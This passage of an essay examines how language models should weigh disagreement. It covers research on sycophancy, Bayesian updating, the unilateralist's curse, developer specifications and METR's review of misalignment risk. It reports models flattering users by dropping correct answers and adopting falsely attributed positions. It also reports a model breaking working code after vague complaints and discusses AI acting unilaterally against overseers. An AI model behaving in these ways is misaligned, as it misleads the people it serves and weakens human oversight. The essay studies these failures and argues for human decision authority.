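In another test, the model's first answer was wrong on half the questions, and on those questions the added sentence endorsed the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score far better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only sycophancy.

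A model that followed the reliable source only when it was correct would have followed it half the time. Sonnet 5 followed it 98% of the time, so it must have accepted nearly all of the source's false claims. Opus 5 followed it 27% of the time, so it must have rejected almost half of the source's corrections, or more. That doesn't prove that Opus 5 was stubborn. If a model is 95% sure of a yes-or-no answer and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 68%. But a well-calibrated model should be less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones, and Opus 5 still rejected many corrections.

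Telling models to be less sycophantic also made them less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the leading models and instructions tested, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in willingness to follow reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

To look for a shared cause, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small models to zero, choosing weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred to users less and performed about as well on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers chose weights again, using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy and following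 reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but apparently not all.

The models in the behavioural tests had to reply with only the letter of an option, which may have made the trade-off look worse. Lee found that when replies were short, the internal signals that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right ones it would give up. When the model had room to finish its reasoning, those signals no longer helped predict which right answers it would give up.

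### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

We can also judge whether a change is warranted by comparing it with what the model's own estimates imply. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this for forecasts of how conversations would end and for moral and cultural judgements, where an answer key may not exist. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. They put these numbers into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the probability the model stated after seeing the evidence.

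Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 60% chance of ending in a deal. It then learns that one side has made a concession, which it considers 60% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. Its probability of a deal should rise to

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.82

If the model predicts 70% when the evidence supports 82%, it has updated too little. If it reaches 82% only after the user adds "I believe they will reach a deal", its error disappears, but for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues found that a user's opinion usually increased the error of predictions that were already too high and reduced the error of those that were too low.

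The user's opinion might be evidence, so the researchers also attributed the same opinion to a named third party. Any extra effect when it came from the user would be a sign of sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini shifted its estimate almost as much for the third party as for the user, whereas Llama 3.2 3B shifted only for the user. Their measure of error is less careful on this point, because the correct figure of 82% gives no weight to anyone's opinion. A model that sensibly moved a little towards a well-informed user could therefore count as less rational. A model can also be perfectly consistent with its own estimates when they are badly wrong.

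They tried two training methods on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trained it to repeat its most consistent predictions whether or not anyone had given an opinion. BayesDPO trained it to prefer whichever of two predictions was closer to the result of Bayes' rule. Both significantly reduced the error. The table shows how far opinions moved the log-odds of the model's predictions. A shift of 0.69 doubles the odds.

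| Version of the model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect of the user's opinion | Total | Total when asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the user's special influence, but mostly by making the model defer to third parties as well. When the researchers asked each question five times, the trained model's total deference was higher than the original model's. BayesDPO reduced total deference with both ways of asking, so it is the more promising method, though it is hard to know whether it would work on a larger model.

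### Recording a judgement before the reply

Bayes' rule separates the evidence a model had before an objection from the evidence the objection adds. A model that reads the objection before assessing its own work may confuse the two, for example by treating the user's unhappiness as proof that its earlier checks were poor. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested a way to prevent this on five of Google's Gemini models. Before reading the user's reply, the model privately lists the main claims behind its work, its confidence in each, and the checks that support them.

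The model's next step depends on its confidence and on the user's reply. If it is confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the model investigates and changes the work only if it finds an error. If it is unsure of the claim in question, it fixes the specific problem the user raised, or first asks what the user means if that is unclear.

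In one test, the models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Without the method, their confidence fell about equally whether or not the code met the requirement, and they reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met. With the method, they reversed one in 6,130 (0.02%).

Another test compared different timings for the record. The models had already produced 15 good reports or calculations and five flawed ones. The good ones received mistaken complaints, and the flawed ones received valid corrections. The table combines the results for five models.

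| Method | Good drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Drafts acceptable after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

The last two rows used the same instructions for the record, so the timing accounts for most of the gain. The Independence principle forbids Ann from discounting Ben's reliability just because he disagrees with her. Writing the record first guards against the opposite mistake of discounting one's own evidence just because someone else disagrees.

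Models told to be stubborn resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones. Bui compared methods by averaging the share of mistaken hints a model resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. On difficult academic questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.1% with no special method, 73.1% with a simple instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, and 76.1% with the record. For the other three models, the record's advantage over that instruction was less than one point. The record was more useful for work with many separate requirements.

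The method can also make models stubborn. On financial questions, where first answers were often wrong and most replies contained helpful hints, it lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 74% to 42%. The stronger Gemini 4.0 Argon's rate fell only from 86% to 84%. Writing down a confident guess first doesn't verify it, so the record should distinguish claims the model has checked from those it hasn't.

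The record can also go wrong over a long conversation. In one coding session, a model resisted a vague complaint but then listed it in its next record as evidence that the code needed work. After another complaint, the model rewrote the code, and the new version no longer met five of the six goals it had met before. The complaints came from simulated users and were usually brief, whereas real users often mix good and bad points in one message.

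### Resistance on moral questions

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then rate them again after reading an argument or other agents' opinions. The dilemmas had no answer key, so the study shows what influenced the models but not whether the new ratings were better.

The models moved more readily towards positions near their own. When an argument recommended a position one or two points away, they moved 30% to 50% of the distance, compared with 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. Separate ratings of how persuasive the arguments were did not explain the difference. Ann could ignore a share larger than the whole bill because a simple check ruled it out, but no such check rules out a moral view for being four points away.

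They also took a position the model had not favoured and told the model it was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o then preferred that position in 91% of cases when it was presented as the model's own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. Newer models were much less susceptible. By the standard of warranted updating, it is reasonable to give some weight to one's own earlier answer, since one may have had good reasons for it, but these models were shown no reasons for the supposed answer, only the word "your". Any method that relies on earlier records carries this risk, because a model can mistake a false record for its own considered judgement.

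In the last experiment, a model discussed each dilemma with three others. Five of the seven models tested did not lose confidence in their original position when one of the others supported it and two opposed it. Counting the model itself, the split was two against two, though Wang and Koch describe this as resisting a majority. When all three others opposed them, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini did not.

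The others were copies of the same model arguing for positions that the researchers had assigned to them, so counting their votes provided no evidence. Wang and Koch conclude that nearness, ownership and headcount are not forms of evidence. That is right about this experiment but too strong for headcount in general, since several independent judgements can be better evidence than one.

### A procedure for disagreement

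These results, and the arguments about peers and shared errors, suggest a procedure for a model that disagrees with several others. Suppose it answers "switch" to the Monty Hall problem, and two other models reply that the chance of winning is 1/2 either way.

The model should work out its answer before reading the others' answers, and record its reasons, its confidence and what it has checked, such as a list of every case. Bui's comparison of records written before and after a complaint is good experimental support for this step, although it covers only Gemini models. The model's confidence should come from checks or a tested track record. The model can't justify that confidence by counting earlier disagreements as the others' mistakes, as the bootstrapping problem shows.

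Next, the AI should ask what the others know. They may have read that the host opens a door at random, in which case 1/2 is right. The philosophical argument for this step is that an opinion is worth more when it rests on information the AI lacks. Some experimental evidence supports it too, since the panels that Mansuri and colleagues studied recovered from wrong starts when members revealed private notes.

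The model should then discount objections that share a source. If it is 97% confident and each objector is right 80% of the time, two independent objections would lower its confidence to about 67%. If both objectors took their answer from the same web page, their objections count as one and lower it only to about 89%. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points to a similar practice in newsrooms, where the two-source rule counts independent sources rather than publications. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists methods that apply the idea to AI systems, such as keeping one report from each source.

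The case for discounting agreement that comes from a shared source is mainly mathematical. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models already give less weight to exact repetitions, but a shared source is harder to notice when the wording differs. It also found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a claim, even when nothing in the conversation shows that the claim came from that source. A model therefore needs reliable information about where the raters and other models got their answers.

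The model should also judge an argument separately from how many opponents make it. If both opponents say that two closed doors must be equally likely, the model has one argument to check, and the list of cases shows the error. Experiments support this approach only in part. In Wu, Li and Li's logic puzzles and in Minority Sentinel, how models argued gave some indication of which were right. But plausible false explanations misled GPT-4o in Hao and colleagues' tests, so the model should rely on a calculation, a test or a source where it can, rather than on how convincing the argument seems.

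Even if the model keeps its answer, it should usually lower its confidence, in this case from 97% to 89%. This follows from Bayes' rule if the others are better than chance and don't all share a misconception. Bui's results don't contradict this, because the complaint about the code was the same whether or not the code was right. BayesDPO suggests that training can bring a small model's stated probabilities closer to those given by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't suggest that such training would help a model facing a real majority.

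Finally, the model should name what would change its answer, such as a different rule for the host or a long run of games in which switching wins only half the time. The support for this step is mostly argument, though in Bui's coding tests, a method that included asking for the failing case reduced needless changes to working code. If the model names the evidence in advance, others can tell it is being stubborn when someone produces that evidence and it still keeps its answer.

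## Holding a judgement, stating it and acting on it

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions. The model calculates that a dose is too high, but four out of five pharmacists think the dose is fine. If the model is right 95% of the time, each pharmacist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model should be about 60% confident that the dose is wrong. That confidence alone doesn't determine whether the model should tell anyone, or whether it should block the prescription.

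### Belief, speech and action

Holding a minority judgement, stating it and acting on it depend on different things, though people may call any of them "standing firm". What to believe depends only on the evidence. What to say also depends on who is listening and what they need to know. What to do also depends on the possible consequences and who has the authority to decide.

A model should often speak up even if it thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose a second look would catch any error, and an overdose would do 100 times as much harm as the delay. The model should then report its doubt whenever it is more than 1% confident that the dose is wrong. If a sixth pharmacist had also approved the dose, the model's confidence would have fallen to 39%, but the model should still have reported its doubt.

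Blocking the prescription is harder to justify. Blocking changes the outcome only if the pharmacist in charge reads the report and still disagrees, and her disagreement is further evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose she took no part in the first review, and accepts 80% of sound corrections and 20% of unsound ones. Her rejection divides the odds that the model is right by four, so its confidence should fall from 60% to 27%. The model would therefore usually be wrong in the cases where blocking changes the outcome. This argument is weaker if she shares a misconception with the first five, because she would then reject sound corrections about as readily as unsound ones.

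The model should therefore keep its own estimate, report it with its reasons, and leave the decision to the pharmacist, who is responsible for the patient's treatment and may know something about the case that the model doesn't. If the model told her the dose was fine just because most of her colleagues think so, it would be hiding its disagreement, and she would miss the warning. The model can also decline to approve the prescription, which leaves her free to approve it herself. Telling the patient to stop taking the medicine is technically only a statement, but it comes close to acting alone, because the patient might stop before anyone had checked the dose.

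### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone is riskier when several agents could take the same step. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 working paper; journal article 2016) considers a group whose members all want only what is good for everyone, and in which any member can take a step that would significantly affect all the others. It shows that if each member acts on personal judgement, the group will take such steps more often than it should.

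Suppose the step would be harmful, and each of five independent agents has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With ten agents, the chance is 65%. Each agent is as careful as before, but the group now acts on the judgement of whichever member is most mistaken. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

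Other agents' inaction can be evidence that a step is harmful. Suppose good and harmful steps are equally common, and each agent judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time. If one agent judges a step to be good, the odds that it is good are 9 to 1. If four other agents have considered the same step and decided against it, their inaction counts as four opposing votes, and the odds become 9/9⁴, or 1 to 729. But if they never thought of the step, or had no opportunity to take it, their inaction is not evidence.

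Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone in such situations. The agents can discuss the step and decide together. Each can adjust its own belief to allow for the unilateralist's curse, or keep its belief but follow the group's decision. The last option suits a model with a minority judgement, because the model can keep that judgement. If three of the five agents must agree before anyone acts, the chance of a mistaken step falls from 41% to 0.9%. If each agent also recognises a good step 90% of the time, the group still takes 99.1% of the good ones.

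*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who acted against the opinion of the time. This weakens the case for conformity, although successful mavericks are easier to remember than those who did quiet harm. The kind of act also matters. Vos Savant needed nobody's permission to publish her answer, and her readers could check it and write back. The case for conformity is strongest when others will have no chance to correct a mistake.

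### When the agents are copies of one model

The 41% figure assumes independent errors, but five copies of a model may all make the same mistake. The table shows the chance of a mistaken step when each agent alone has a 10% chance of misjudging it. In the middle row, all the copies misjudge the same 5% of harmful steps, and each independently misjudges 5.3% of the rest.

| How the errors are related | Any one agent can act | Three of five must agree |
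|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 5.1% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to copies that always agree, since five of them are no more likely to act wrongly than one. But voting, the usual remedy, doesn't help either, because all the copies would vote for the same mistake. An outside check is much more useful. If the copies have a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a person who must also approve the step independently approves one harmful step in ten, the chance of a mistake falls to 1%.

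Copies of a deployed model also work on different problems, and each problem is another chance to make a mistake. If a model wrongly acts alone in one in every 100,000 conversations where it could, a million such conversations will produce about ten mistaken acts. Someone deciding whether a model may act alone is therefore setting a policy for all its copies, and should judge it by its results across all those conversations rather than by how convincing one case looks.

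### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published documents that separate belief, speech and action in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) doesn't require its model Claude to defer to anyone, including Anthropic, about what is true. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even if that means disagreeing with an official body. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it should basically never lie, even to be kind.

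The rules on action are stricter. Claude may object and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it must not use deception, sabotage or escape from monitoring to get its way. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage under which Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude can decline part of a task without explaining why, but it must not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good rule for people too.

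OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic", "Express uncertainty" and "Highlight possible misalignments". Under the last rule, a model that thinks a user is making a mistake should voice its concern but respect the user's decision. By the end of 2025, the Model Spec also barred models from pursuing aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

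OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how firmly they fix these rules. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules against lying and sycophancy were defaults that a user could override, and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline that context could override. Anthropic treats honesty as almost absolute. If a model hides its doubts at a user's request, people who read its answers later won't know that it disagreed.

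Neither document shows how the models behave in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe published tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules, and described the Model Spec as "a living document" that the company keeps revising.

It may also be hard to train a model to yield in what it does without teaching it to yield in what it says. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 only on examples of keeping an answer, it accepted justified corrections less often on one set of questions. Training a model only on examples of giving way might similarly teach it to agree. A safer training set would include cases where the model says plainly that a decision is mistaken but leaves it in place.

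### What deference costs

The obvious objection to a model leaving decisions to people is that they will make mistakes it could have prevented. In Microsoft's October 2026 results, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of difficult cases correctly, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. If their errors are independent and they never make the same wrong diagnosis, physicians who always kept their own diagnosis would be right in about 9 of every 100 disagreements, compared with about 76 if they always accepted the system's.

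Much of that loss comes from physicians ignoring the system's advice rather than from letting them decide. Suppose they read the system's reasons, and accept its diagnosis in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where they are right. They would then reach the right diagnosis in about 68 of the 100 cases, compared with 76 if they had to accept the system's answer every time. The gap would be larger if physicians were too busy to read the reasons, or couldn't tell good ones from bad.

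In November 2026 this became a public argument about how much authority people should give to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show they are safer. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future.

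Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that society should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if an AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted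 that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction explains why the comparison with cars has limits. A self-driving car has to brake before anyone could read its reasons, so people must decide in advance whether to let it drive. They can base that decision on how often it crashes and withdraw permission if its record gets worse. No similar count could show that an AI had distributed a country's wealth correctly, because that is largely a question of value. A majority can have the authority to decide such a question even if its agreement is not evidence that the decision is correct.

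People who delegate enough separate tasks may lose much of their control without ever deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People who can't follow a model's reasons can still hold the power to decide, but they would have little basis for using it.

The main reply to the objection is that nobody can yet reliably tell when a model's judgement should override people's. Suppose a wrongful override does 30 times as much harm as a rightful one does good. The model must then be right in more than 30 of every 31 overrides, or about 97%, to do more good than harm. For developers to be 95% confident that the model errs less than 1% of the time, it would have to make no mistakes in about 300 randomly chosen settled cases. There are rarely that many settled cases of one kind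 of serious dispute.

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it matters. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

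METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides the best recent example of an outside check. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

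This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. The review concerns harmful aims, so it bears on whether Claude should act without permission on its answers about medicine or probability, but it doesn't show that those answers are unreliable. If the low risk depends mainly on limited capabilities, it is a poor reason to give more capable models more freedom.

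Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might find a real gap in the argument, but its approval can't establish that Claude is trustworthy, just as Roxanne can't confirm that her petrol gauge is accurate by reading it again.

Even if we accept the reply, Claude will sometimes hold back when acting would have been right. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution and hopes the losses will be small. The reply is also weaker where people can check a model's record. A hospital that has settled thousands of disputes about doses could reasonably let a model put certain prescriptions on hold. The pharmacists would have delegated that power and could take it back.

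### A dissent report for the Monty Hall panel

If people are going to decide, they need to know what the model would have told them and how to check it. Suppose the model answers "switch" to the Monty Hall problem and one of the five raters agrees. The other four say that switching makes no difference, and all give the same reason. The model was 97% confident before it read the votes, and each rater is right 80% of the time on such questions. A useful report could be as short as this:

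| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Both answers | Switching wins 2/3 of the time (the model and one rater), or 1/2 of the time (four raters). |
| Confidence | 97% in 2/3, if the four raters' shared argument counts as one vote. 34% if it counts as four. |
| Reasons | The first choice is wrong two times in three. The host knows where the car is and must reveal a goat, so whenever the first choice is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door. The four raters treat the two closed doors as equally likely, which would be correct if he had opened a door at random. |
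| Check | Confirm the host's rule. Then play 100 rounds with three cards, switching every time, and count the wins. |

The report gives two confidence figures because the model's confidence depends on how it counts the votes. If the four raters' votes count as one, the fifth rater's vote cancels them out and the model's confidence doesn't change. If all four reasoned independently, there are three net votes against the model, and it should yield. A reader who knows how the raters worked may be better able than the model to choose between the two figures.

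The check makes the choice almost irrelevant. A win is 4/3 times as likely if the true chance is 2/3 as it is if the chance is 1/2, and a loss is 2/3 times as likely. If switching wins 67 of the 100 rounds, the odds for 2/3 are multiplied by

(4/3)⁶⁷ × (2/3)³³ ≈ 360

That would raise even a reader who started at 34% to more than 99%. If switching wins only 50 rounds, the odds fall by about the same factor, and a reader who started at 97% should drop to about 8%. The game takes less than an hour with cards or a moment with a computer, and nobody has to trust the model. But it must use the host's actual rule, which the reader has to confirm before playing.

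Many disagreements can't be checked this well. If the model objects to the doctor's lie to a dying patient, it can suggest finding out how often such patients learn the truth. It should then say that the answer wouldn't settle how much honesty matters compared with comfort, and leave that question to the people responsible.

Developers could also ask for these reports before they train on raters' votes. If the model attached one to the four-to-one vote, the developers could play the game and, if the label was wrong, correct it before fitting the reward model. They should base the label on the game's result, because a model that could relabel its training data whenever it disagreed would be acting on its judgement rather than only stating it.
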